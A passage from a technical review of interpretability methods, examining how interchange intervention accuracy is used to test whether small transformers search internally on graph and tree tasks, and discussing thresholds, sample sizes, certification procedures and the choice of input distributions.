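They applied this to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead, and found that the algorithm explained almost all inputs for the trained networks. The procedure did not find the algorithm in an untrained network. This is closer to classifying individual inputs than averaging over swaps is, but the criterion differs from IIA's. The procedure discards operations that do not fit the hypothesis, so an input can count as explained even if a shortcut also contributes to the answer. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge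 that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. The share of inputs explained also depends on the threshold, since a lower one marks more operations as important and makes an unbroken chain easier to find. The untrained network is a lenient control because it cannot do the task at all, and a network that solved many inputs by a shortcut would be a harder test.

The fraction of eight-layer networks that learned the training task fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero for the largest, with 14 random initializations tried for each graph size. Larger networks did not learn the task more reliably, and letting the networks write out intermediate steps did not solve the problem. These networks failed to learn the algorithm during training, which is different from a trained network reaching its limit on a deep input. The results also come from small transformers trained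 on a single task, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger networks would behave differently.

### Why networks have a depth limit and a shortcut

A network with a fixed number of layers can combine only a limited number of steps in one pass. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, calculate this limit for a simplified transformer that decides which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. Each attention layer multiplies together three copies of the current information about which nodes can reach each other, so the range can triple with every layer. They prove that a network with L layers can be perfect on every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. If its weights are not negative, it must fail on some graph in which two connected nodes are 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart.

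Trained networks reached this limit. Accuracy was above 99% for pairs of nodes up to nine steps apart with two layers, and up to 27 steps apart with three layers. Predictions were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit.

Ye and colleagues also explain why a network that can search would learn a shortcut as well. The shortcut in their task is to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. They show that the trained weights split approximately into a part that follows paths and a part that counts edges. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the path-following part, only the edge-counting part can reduce the error, so training on many such examples strengthens it. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the edge-counting part, because it predicts connections that do not exist.

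Removing the overly deep graphs from the training data largely removed the shortcut. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new random graphs, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, which is within the network's range. The same kind of network generalised to these chains when trained only on graphs within that range.

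A shortcut that a network learns from deep inputs can therefore also affect its answers on shallow ones, so for these networks it would be wrong to label every input within the depth limit a search input. The path-finding network of Brinkmann and colleagues seems to divide its inputs more cleanly, since replacing the register tokens had no effect on short paths. But that experiment did not test whether the rule about leaves also contributes to the network's answers on short paths.

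Ma and Sojoudi describe a transformer that searches ahead up to a fixed distance and follows a simpler rule beyond it. Their network explores a directed graph by writing out one node after another. At each step it checks whether any unvisited child of the current node leads to the goal within that distance. If so, it moves to the first such child. Otherwise it moves to the first unvisited child, or backtracks if there is none.

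They prove that for every k of at least 3, a transformer with k layers can carry out this procedure with a look-ahead of

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, counted from the current node. The first two layers collect the edges and each node's direct neighbours, and the last layer chooses the move. Each layer in between doubles the distance that the network can check. Three, four, five and six layers give look-aheads of 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps.

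The theorem gives a reason to expect look-ahead to depend on depth, but it does not limit how far a network can look. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them or whether another design could look further. The paper's training results are for a two-layer network without this look-ahead, and Ma and Sojoudi caution that large trained models appear to search only approximately. When no child passes the check, their network still searches through the steps it writes out, but it does not choose the next node by an internal search that has found the goal. A claim that it searches within a single pass would therefore be false for those inputs.

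The number of layers is not enough to determine where a particular network stops searching. With six layers, a climb of one edge per layer covers five edges, Ma and Sojoudi's construction looks nine steps ahead, and Ye and colleagues' limit is 729 steps. These figures come from different tasks and types of transformer, but they are far enough apart that researchers have to measure the limit for each network. Some path-finding networks may not work layer by layer. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts shortest paths using distances between its internal representations of edges, and contrasts this with the layer-by-layer climb that Brinkmann and colleagues found.

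### The missing interchange tests

No published study appears to report IIA by class of input for a path-finding hypothesis. The same seems true of minimax, which chooses a move in a two-player game by assuming the opponent will make the best reply, and of A*, which finds short paths using an estimate of the remaining distance. Li and colleagues use IIA in their subset analyses, but on logic and list-retrieval tasks.

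Related studies answer different questions. The work on maze-solving transformers that *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises mainly examines how networks represent the map. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) says that earlier studies of maze, Othello and chess networks likewise describe representations but not the algorithm that uses them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) presents causal evidence that future moves affect a network's choice, but does not summarise it as an interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers have also trained transformers to write out the steps of A*, but such a network searches in its output, which is not evidence of search within a single pass.

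The network of Brinkmann and colleagues would suit an interchange test, because the edges to the goal can be counted before running the network. A researcher could align the goal's parent with the output of the second layer's head, copy that output between trees at the first move, and class the input pairs by the copied node's depth in the base tree. Four layers remain after the swap, so if the network climbs the tree as described, IIA on discriminating pairs should be close to 1 when the copied node lies at most four edges below the root.

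At greater depths the prediction is less certain. The swap does not alter the register tokens, which still hold partial climbs through the base tree, so the network may complete some of the longer paths. The rule about leaves could also produce the predicted answer by coincidence, so the researcher would have to exclude pairs where the rule and the climb give the same first step. Otherwise, a high score on deep trees could reflect the rule instead of search.

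## How high the accuracy must be

In the interchange test proposed for the path-finding network, IIA on shallow trees should be "close to 1". The theory behind IIA requires a threshold but does not set one, so a researcher must decide how far below 1 IIA may fall before rejecting the claim that the network searches.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from an exact standard. Each causal model has a set of allowed interventions. A researcher can intervene on the low-level model and translate the resulting state into high-level variables, or translate the input and the intervention first and then run the high-level model. Abstraction is exact if both routes give the same result for every input and every allowed intervention, so a single failed swap refutes a claim of exact abstraction. A successful swap is weaker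 evidence. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls it "a piece of evidence in favor of the hypothesis".

Even an IIA of 1 over all possible swaps does not establish exact abstraction in this general sense. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that IIA compares only outputs, so intermediate variables may behave differently from their counterparts in the high-level model. Suppose, for example, that the high-level model has a variable for every node of the climb. Swapping the goal's parent could always produce the right first step even if the activations aligned with the next node up did not change as the model predicts.

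Geiger and colleagues consider a graded notion more useful in practice. Their definition of approximate abstraction requires three choices:

- a measure of similarity between the states that the two models reach after matching interventions
- a probability distribution over interventions
- a statistic that summarises the similarity over that distribution

If the result is above a cut-off η, the high-level model is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. The definition does not set a value for η. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean.

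### The mean or the worst case

Beckers and colleagues use the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the mean. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) uses a similar measure, the greatest distance between the probability distributions that the two routes produce, which is zero for an exact abstraction. IIA scores each swap as either right or wrong, so its worst case is 0 if even one swap fails, and a worst-case threshold would again require every swap to succeed. A more informative worst case needs a graded comparison, such as the probability that the network assigns to the predicted answer after each swap.

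The worst case can be much worse than the mean. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) examines three circuits, which are small sets of components that researchers believe account for a language model's behaviour on some task. It compares each circuit's output probabilities with those of the full model on a million random pairs of inputs. For two of the three tasks, the worst discrepancies were more than five standard deviations from the mean.

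A worst case found by sampling can only get worse as the sample grows, and a single odd input can determine it. For a network that searches on only some inputs, a compromise is to calculate the mean separately for each class of input, such as each path length, and report the lowest mean.

A single overall mean could hide a class of inputs on which the network uses a shortcut instead of searching. If swaps succeed only when the network searches on both inputs, it can use a shortcut on 5% of its inputs and still reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90. If half of the other swaps give the predicted answer by chance, it can use a shortcut on slightly more than 10% of its inputs and still reach 0.90.

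### What could justify a cut-off

A round number such as 0.9 is an arbitrary threshold unless something justifies it. The invented network, with an IIA of 0.75, would pass at a threshold of 0.7 and fail at 0.8. One way to justify a threshold is to compare the network's score with the scores of rival hypotheses and with the score a network could get without using the hypothesised variable.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made both comparisons for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Given a price and two bounds, Alpaca had to say whether the price lay between them. They tested four high-level models that would each solve the task perfectly, and learned a separate rotation for each. For comparison, they measured IIA with random rotations.

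| Hypothesis | What the intermediate variables hold | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |
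| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the bounds | 0.70 | About 0.60 |

All four hypotheses would pass a cut-off of 0.7. The first two are compatible, since checking both bounds includes checking the lower one. But comparing the price with each bound is a different algorithm from measuring its distance from the mid-point, so the second and fourth cannot both fully describe how Alpaca reaches its answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that only the two boundary hypotheses are accurate.

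A cut-off of 0.9 would instead be too high, because it would reject the hypothesis with both boundaries. Alpaca answers only 85% of the prompts correctly, and its mistakes limit the IIA of a high-level model that always answers correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore colour their charts on a scale from a baseline score to Alpaca's accuracy. If the random-rotation score counts as 0 and an IIA of 0.85 as 1, the four hypotheses score about 1.14, 1.03, 0.48 and 0.40. This separates them much more clearly than the raw figures do, but researchers must still choose a cut-off on the new scale.

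Wu and colleagues also applied their method to an untrained network of the same design, which got almost none of the answers right. The IIA still reached 0.69 at some positions, close to the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most frequent answer. The IIA fell to zero when they tested the same alignments on changed prompts. On this task, an IIA of 0.7 is therefore barely above what a network can score without any relevant algorithm. The baseline depends on the task and the set of input pairs, which determine how often a network that ignores the swap gives the predicted answer.

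Whether an accuracy threshold can rule out a rival hypothesis depends on how often the two hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose they disagree on a fraction d of the same swaps. At most one of them can be right about each of those swaps, so their IIAs add up to at most 2 − d, and both can reach 1 − d/2. For example, two hypotheses that disagree on 20% of swaps can both score 0.9. If a researcher tests only the swaps on which they disagree, they cannot both score above 0.5.

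This limit does not apply when each hypothesis has its own alignment, as in the Alpaca study, because the researcher then performs different swaps for each hypothesis. Rival hypotheses about GPT-2 have tied at an accuracy of about 0.8, so a higher cut-off can still leave more than one.

A cut-off could also be based on how much harm a mistake would do. If accepting a false claim does nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one, a researcher should accept the claim only when at least 90% sure of it. An IIA of 0.9 does not by itself justify being 90% sure, because that also depends on how often false claims reach each score. The harm from mistakes bears more directly on the choice of statistic. The mean is suitable if every wrong prediction does the same damage, and the worst case is more suitable if a single wrong prediction could be disastrous.

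Some thresholds are calculated from the data. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) sets its threshold at 1.645 times the largest standard error, or about 0.151 with 20,000 samples. Noise alone would exceed this less than 5% of the time, and ten of the paper's twelve expected results pass. Passing such a threshold can show that an effect is real, but not that it is large enough to support a claim about an algorithm. The threshold also shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

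### How many swaps a claim needs

Since researchers usually test a sample of swaps, the measured IIA differs from the true one by chance. If the true IIA were exactly 0.9, about half of all large samples would score above 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, gives a sample size that is always sufficient. To be within ε of the true mean with a confidence of 1 − δ, a researcher needs

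$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent swaps. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 swaps and a margin of 0.02 requires 4,612. A score of 0.92 from 738 swaps is therefore compatible with any true IIA from 0.87 to 0.97 and does not establish that it is at least 0.9.

The swaps must be independent, which means drawing a new base and source for each one. Testing all 2,500 ordered pairs formed from 50 inputs gives much less information than 2,500 independent swaps, because one unusual input affects 99 of the pairs.

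Testing several subsets requires a larger sample for each, because every added subset is another chance of a misleading result. Dividing the 5% risk equally among ten subsets leaves 0.5% for each. A margin of 0.05 then requires 1,199 swaps per subset, or almost 12,000 in total. The same problem arises when a researcher tests many locations in a network and reports only the best result. Wu and colleagues report the highest IIA across positions and layers, from the best of three training runs, so their figures are probably somewhat too high.

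Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when nearly every swap succeeds. After 300 swaps without a failure, it only rules out failure rates above about 7%. The 1% limit given earlier for this case comes from the exact probability of seeing no failures in 300 swaps if the failure rate is 1% (0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05).

Much smaller samples can be enough to tell a good explanation from a clearly broken one. Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, using both known explanations and versions altered to be invalid. Their own measure, which also intervenes on parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant, passed every test and could stabilize after 30 interventions. But for an accuracy between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin after 30 swaps is about 0.25, which is too wide to choose between cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9.

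### Certified Interventional Fidelity

These sample sizes assume that the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. But researchers often watch the score and stop when it looks convincing, or look for more failures like those they have seen. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a procedure that allows for both.

The researcher first declares the estimand, which is the quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. To do so, they specify a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1 for each result. The estimand is the mean score over the two distributions. If the score is 1 when the network and the high-level model agree and 0 otherwise, the estimand is IIA.

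The next step is to calculate an interval that remains valid however often the researcher checks it. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size, and with repeated checks these chances accumulate. Asiaee's simplest solution divides the 5% among all possible sample sizes. Size n gets a share of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The margin after n swaps is

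$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

and the chance that the interval ever misses the true value is at most 5%. The margin shrinks to 0.05 after 4,172 swaps, compared with 738 for a single check.

Asiaee also uses a method based on betting, which needs far fewer swaps when nearly all of them succeed. To test whether the failure rate could be 10%, the researcher starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the rate is lower. With the largest bet allowed, the stake grows by 5% after each success and shrinks by 45% after each failure, so it takes 62 successes in a row to reach 20, and each failure cancels about 12 successes. If the failure rate really were 10%, the stake would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher can rule out that rate if it does. Repeating the test for every possible failure rate gives an interval.

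The procedure also lets the researcher test suspected failures more often without changing the estimand. The researcher draws a share α of the interventions from a distribution that favours the suspected cases and the rest from the declared distribution, then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. Suppose deep trees make up 5% of the declared sources, and the researcher draws 30% of the sources from deep trees alone and the other 70% from the declared distribution. Deep trees then make up 33.5% of the sources, and each of their results gets a weight of 0.05/0.335, or about 0.15. The base inputs still come from the declared distribution.

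To certify that IIA is at least some level, such as 0.9, the researcher stops testing as soon as the lower end of the interval reaches that level. If the budget runs out first, the result is "not certified", which does not mean the claim is false.

Asiaee tested the procedure on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The high-level models were reduced versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each intervention swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images. When half of the units were swapped on average, the best reduced network scored 0.689, so none could be certified at 0.90. The same reduced network scored 0.990 when only a tenth were swapped. A cut-off therefore has little meaning unless the researcher also states the interventions.

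With a tenth of the units swapped, the betting method certified this reduced network at 0.90 after 64 swaps, compared with 1,141 for the Hoeffding method. Certifying another reduced network, which scored 0.984, at 0.95 took 342 swaps by betting and 9,849 by the Hoeffding method. Certification took many more swaps when the score was close to the cut-off. A reduced network that scored 0.917 needed 4,725 swaps to be certified at 0.90 by betting, and the Hoeffding method could not certify it within 10,000.

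The second experiment tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, replaced the circuit's activations with those from an intact prompt, and measured how much of the original preference for the right name returned. This is a recovery score, not IIA. Estimated recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. For the largest circuit, the betting method needed 102 runs to certify a recovery of at least 0.90, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,875.

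Asiaee summarises the betting method as needing 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than a Hoeffding method, which uses far more swaps than necessary, especially at high scores. Even a perfect copy of the digit network needed 889 swaps to reach 0.90 with the Hoeffding method. A researcher who fixes the sample size in advance and sees no failures can establish an IIA of at least 0.90 with 95% confidence from 29 swaps. The advantage of betting over this exact calculation is that the researcher can keep checking the result as swaps accumulate. In a simulation with a check after every ten swaps, the 95% betting interval contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

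Targeting suspected failures did not reduce the number of swaps needed. For one borderline case, certification at 0.90 took a median of 1,217 swaps with ordinary sampling, and 1,708 and 3,800 with the two targeted methods. Showing that a poor score was below 0.70 took a median of 88 swaps with ordinary sampling, and 118 and 201 with the targeted methods. Each median comes from only five runs, but nothing in these results suggests that targeted sampling makes certification faster.

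### Certified averages and rare inputs

A high average accuracy does not show that a network searches on rare kinds of input. Suppose a network uses a shortcut on 2% of its inputs, and every swap involving one of them fails while all others succeed. The IIA is 0.98², or about 0.96, so with enough swaps a researcher could certify that it is at least 0.95. The claim that the network searches on every input would still be false, because it does not search on that 2%.

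The sample may not even include such inputs. In the digit experiment, the fastest certification at 0.90 took 64 swaps. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 randomly chosen bases belongs to it. Targeted sampling can reveal failures on such inputs, but the weights then reduce those failures to their small share of the average.

To support a claim about the rare class, a researcher must declare a separate estimand, such as the IIA for bases in that class, and calculate its own interval. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 swaps with bases from the class. If the class makes up 1% of inputs, collecting them by random sampling would take about 73,800 swaps. Sampling the class directly avoids the extra swaps, but only if the researcher can already describe the class, for instance by path length.

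## Which inputs the accuracy is averaged over

IIA is a property of a network together with a distribution over bases, sources and variables. If a researcher changes how often each kind of input appears, the score changes too, even though the network, the high-level model and the alignment stay the same. The invented network with an IIA of 0.75 illustrates how large the effect can be. If search inputs make up a share p of both the bases and the sources, the four agreement rates in its earlier table give

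$$\mathrm{IIA}(p) = 0.98\,p^2 + (0.40 + 0.30)\,p(1-p) + 0.25\,(1-p)^2$$

| Share of search inputs | IIA | At a cut-off of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.92 | Passes |
| 80% | 0.75 | Fails |
| 50% | 0.48 | Fails |

The network passes only if search inputs make up at least 93.5% of the test collection, so two researchers with different collections could reach opposite conclusions about the same network without either making a mistake.

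Bases and sources may also come from different distributions. If half the bases and all the sources are search inputs, the IIA is 0.64. The IIA also depends on how the researcher pairs bases with sources. When half the inputs are search inputs, the IIA is 0.48 with random pairing and rises to 0.615 if each base is paired with a source of the same kind.

The choice of variables has a similar effect. Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the swap succeeds for every variable. If a high-level model has two variables and 90% of the swaps succeed for each, averaging over the variables gives 0.90, while requiring both to succeed could give anything from 0.80 to 0.90. In Asiaee's digit experiment, the number of units swapped at once affected whether one explanation looked better than the other. The explanations were two reduced networks with 128 units each, one made by merging units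 and the other by deleting them. When a tenth of the units were swapped on average, the merged network scored 0.956 and the other 0.917. When half were swapped, they scored 0.483 and 0.493, a tie within the margin of error. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

A researcher who can sort the inputs into classes beforehand, for instance by path length, can report the agreement for each combination of base class and source class. Readers can then calculate the IIA for any mix, as in the table above. This assumes that agreement within each combination stays the same in a new collection, which may not be true if the new collection's search inputs are harder.

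### Ordinary inputs and hard inputs

The obvious choice is to test inputs like those the network was trained on or receives in use, since the average then describes its usual behaviour. In causal scrubbing, Redwood Research treats every hypothesis as an explanation of an average over a stated distribution. In one of its examples, the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John explains GPT-2's low loss on an artificial collection of such sentences, but the claim does not extend to text in general.

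Ordinary inputs, however, may rarely require search. In the graph experiments described earlier, randomly generated graphs mostly needed a lookahead of only one or two steps. Accuracy averaged over such graphs, whether high or low, would reveal almost nothing about deeper search.

Easy inputs have misled researchers before. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the strongest evidence for retrieval by position came from lists of two or three groups, with questions only about the last item in a group. In lists of 20 groups, a causal model based on position alone predicted the network's output probabilities slightly worse than one that gave every group the same probability (average similarity 0.44 compared with 0.50).

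The results also depended on which of the three items in each group the question asked for. When it asked for the first item, removing the stored name from the causal model with all three mechanisms lowered the similarity only from 0.95 to 0.94, while removing the pointer lowered it to 0.69. When it asked for the third item, removing the name lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the pointer lowered it only to 0.92. A researcher who asked only one type of question could have concluded that the network uses two mechanisms instead of three.

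The alternative is to choose hard inputs on which a known shortcut fails, such as trees where the goal is in the smaller branch. Studies of chess networks similarly select difficult puzzles. If the network answers correctly on such inputs, it cannot be relying on that shortcut alone, and a high IIA on them supports the claim that it can search.

But we can learn little from a hard collection about how often the network searches. Suppose the goal is in the smaller branch in 10% of ordinary trees, and the IIA on those trees is 0.98. The network might climb from the goal on every tree, or only on those 10%.

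Hard inputs are also less necessary for IIA than for ordinary accuracy, because a swap can distinguish the climb from the larger-branch rule even on a tree where both give the right answer, as in the earlier example with two trees. So a researcher can test ordinary inputs with well-chosen swaps and use a collection of hard inputs as a separate check.

### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers often discard the inputs that the network gets wrong before they measure IIA. Li and colleagues do this to separate failures of the interpretation from failures at the task. Otherwise, the network's mistakes would count against the hypothesis even if the hypothesis described every successful run. The filter removed few inputs in their logic and list-retrieval experiments, because the networks answered more than 98% of them correctly.

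If a network searches on only some inputs, the filter can remove much of the evidence against the search claim, because errors often reveal a shortcut. Suppose the invented network is always right on its search inputs, which make up 80% of the total, and its shortcut is right half the time. The filter removes half of the shortcut inputs, which raises the share of search inputs to 89% and the IIA from 0.75 to 0.85. If the shortcut is right only a fifth of the time, the share rises to 95% and the IIA to 0.92, so a less accurate shortcut makes the search hypothesis look better. These figures assume that the remaining shortcut inputs behave like the discarded ones when swapped. A researcher who uses the filter should at least report how many inputs it removed.

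Inputs that a network answers wrongly can still be informative. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, learned an alignment from a network's own answers, right or wrong, instead of from an algorithm's predictions. The network, Gemma 2 2B, correctly answered about 80% of the four-option science questions in their training set. For 589 pairs of new questions, they copied the aligned activations from the source question to the other question in the pair. After 94.8% of these swaps, the network chose the option in the same position as its choice on the source question. It had answered the source question wrongly in 111 of the pairs, and the swap still carried over its wrong choice in 85.9% of those.

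With an alignment learned from the correct answers, this happened in only 72.1% of the 111 pairs. But that alignment did slightly better, 71.5% to 70.0%, on the usual score, which keeps only correctly answered questions and compares the output with the correct answer. So which alignment looks better depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the network solves the task or what it does on every input.

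In a simpler multiple-choice task, Muratore and Mathis also dropped the filter while learning the alignment, which lowered the IIA by only 0.9 percentage points. The filter may therefore matter less for finding an alignment than for deciding which inputs a claim covers.

The same idea could help test a claim that a network searches. Suppose the path-finding network gives a wrong answer on some tree. If it climbed from the wrong parent, copying that stored parent into its runs on other trees should make it climb from the same wrong node. If the swaps have no consistent effect, the network may have used a shortcut or stored the parent elsewhere. Discarding the tree would hide this difference.

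### Swaps that should change nothing

When a researcher pairs bases and sources at random, the high-level model often predicts that a swap will leave the answer unchanged. If this is true of half the pairs, a network that answers correctly but ignores the variable scores 0.5. More generally, let q be the share of such pairs, and D the agreement on the rest. If the network succeeds on every pair that calls for no change,

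$$\mathrm{IIA} = q + (1-q)\,D$$

With q at 0.5, an IIA of 0.90 means that only 80% of the swaps that should change the answer do so as predicted.

Muratore and Mathis report a baseline that probably reflects this effect. They tested a variable for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question by swapping randomly chosen directions in activation space. The IIA was 33% for all three language models, both on average over the layers and at the best layer. Random directions usually carry little of any particular variable, so about a third of the pairs probably required no change. Their own method's lowest score for this variable at its best layer was 89%, which would then mean success on about 84% of the pairs that did require one.

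Discriminating pairs remove this baseline. They also exclude swaps that would succeed by copying the source's finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had this problem with their original pairs, where the pointer hypothesis predicted the same word as the source's answer, so they could not tell whether the swap had copied a pointer or the answer.

They therefore built new pairs in which the source's answer did not appear in the base prompt. The base listed ale, jam, pie and tea, while the source's answer was "cod". A copied pointer to "cod" would have no target in the base, but a copied answer would still produce "cod". When they swapped activations just before the layer where the network retrieves its answer, the network did not output "cod", which supports the pointer hypothesis. The same swap one layer later did produce "cod". The network could therefore output a word missing from its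 prompt, so a general tendency to avoid such words does not explain the result at the earlier layer.

Testing only discriminating pairs leaves out a useful control. In the other pairs, the swap should not change the answer, and if it does, that suggests the alignment includes something besides the intended variable. In one factual-recall benchmark, for example, swapping the activations for a city's continent should not affect the answer to a question about its language. It is better to report these pairs separately than to average them with the discriminating ones or leave them out.

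Restricting the average to discriminating pairs can also change the mix of inputs. Suppose nine tenths of the possible parents in a base tree lie in the same branch as the goal. Only one copied parent in ten would then change the predicted first step, compared with one in two if the branches are equal. Sampling evenly from all discriminating pairs would therefore over-represent balanced trees among the bases. If the network searches only when the branches are balanced, the result would overstate how often it searches. The researcher can avoid this by drawing the base from the declared distribution first and then looking for a source that makes the pair discriminating.

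The pairs used for learning an alignment seem to need less careful matching. When Muratore and Mathis kept the same bases and sources but shuffled how they were paired, the IIA fell by 0.07 percentage points if they trained on the network's own answers and by 1.34 points if they trained on the correct ones. Taking the sources from the prompts already used as bases lowered it by a further 5.6 points in the first case, so a varied set of sources mattered more than the matching.

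### A perfect score on an odd subset

The choice of inputs can also make a false hypothesis look perfect. In an example from discussions of causal scrubbing, a network has learned to output sin x from data that nearly all follow that curve. A researcher tests a hypothesis only on a few unusual points whose recorded value is 0, and the replacements turn the network's outputs into cos x. Over whole periods, the average squared distance from 0 is 0.5 for both curves, so the loss stays the same and the hypothesis appears to explain the network fully, although the outputs are quite different. On the ordinary data, the same replacements would raise the loss from about 0 to 1, which is as bad as shuffling the labels.

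One remedy is to compare each output after the replacements with the network's original output on the same input. Redwood Research prefers the average loss, because matching every output would require also explaining noise, such as the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network. Matching outputs would not guarantee a complete explanation either. If two components each produce the behaviour and a third cancels one of them, a hypothesis that includes only one component could still reproduce every output.

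IIA compares outputs one swap at a time, so it would detect the change from sin x to cos x. An odd choice of inputs can still make it misleading. If the predicted answer after every swap in a test were B, a network that always answered B would have an IIA of 1.

### Whether a verified mechanism helps on other inputs

Since IIA depends on the distribution, a high score on one collection might be useless for predicting behaviour on another. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the most direct evidence on this question, though none of their tasks involves search. They studied the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks:

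- picking the name that is not repeated in a sentence
- judging whether a price lies between two bounds
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books

The high-level model for each task came from earlier research, and its alignment was learned from inputs that the network answered correctly. The inputs were then changed in ten ways that should not affect how to solve the task, such as adding typos, replacing the currency symbol or writing the names in Chinese. These changes lowered the network's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%.

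Huang and colleagues aimed to predict which of the network's answers on new inputs were correct. In their main method, counterfactual simulation, they use the new input as the source and copy its aligned activations into the network's runs on several base inputs that it is known to answer correctly. They then measure how well the outputs match the high-level model's predictions. If they match, the method predicts that the network's answer on the new input is correct.

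Each method's score is its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. With Chinese names it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best method based on the network's confidence. With a different currency symbol, the scores were 0.856 and 0.631.

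In a further test, Huang and colleagues varied how far the inputs departed from the originals by placing two example cities from a single country before the question. The network was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. A standard confidence score fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

These results suggest that a mechanism verified on one distribution can be informative about another, but not that its IIA will be the same on both. The method is useful because the mechanism works on some of the changed inputs and fails on others, and the swaps help identify which.

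The evidence has further limits for search claims. The new input is always the source, so the method tests whether the network writes the variable there, but only partly tests whether the network uses it. A network that wrote the goal's parent and then reached the same answer by a shortcut would pass. The changes also left the structure of each task intact, whereas moving from shallow to deep trees adds steps. A network verified to climb shallow trees may have too few layers to climb deep ones.

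Variables with a high IIA on the original inputs were not always useful for prediction either. Alignments with higher IIAs predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers had high IIAs but predicted correctness poorly on the changed inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. The goal's parent in the path-finding network could be such a variable, since the second layer should write it on both deep and shallow trees. A high IIA for the parent on shallow trees would then poorly predict whether the network completes the climb on deep ones.

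The method also worked less well where the high-level model was vague. The exam questions span many subjects, but their high-level model covered only the multiple-choice format. On the original versions of these questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the confidence score.

In the price task, Huang and colleagues noticed signs that the network answered "no" without checking the upper bound when the price failed the lower-bound check. If so, the complete algorithm would describe the network only on prices that pass the lower-bound check, and the IIA for the upper-bound variable would depend on how many such prices the test included.

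## Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

A researcher can separate shallow trees from deep ones before running any swaps, but often nobody knows in advance what distinguishes the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. The researcher can then look for those inputs by testing swaps between every pair in a sample and finding a large group within which the swaps come out as predicted. Researchers have developed this idea in three stages, using tasks in language, arithmetic and logic, none of which involves search.

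### Groups without a failed swap

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) present an early version in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each of their 2,678 examples contains two sentences that differ in a single word, with a more general word in one sentence than in the other, such as "plants" and "flowers". In 1,202 examples the sentences contain "not", which reverses the inference. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

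The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two words is more general. If the sentences contain "not", the output rule reverses this relation before producing the answer. Suppose the base question is whether "not holding flowers" follows from "not holding plants", and the source question is whether "holding plants" follows from "holding flowers". The answer to both is yes. If we copy the source's relation into the base, the high-level model reverses it and outputs no, so this is a discriminating pair.

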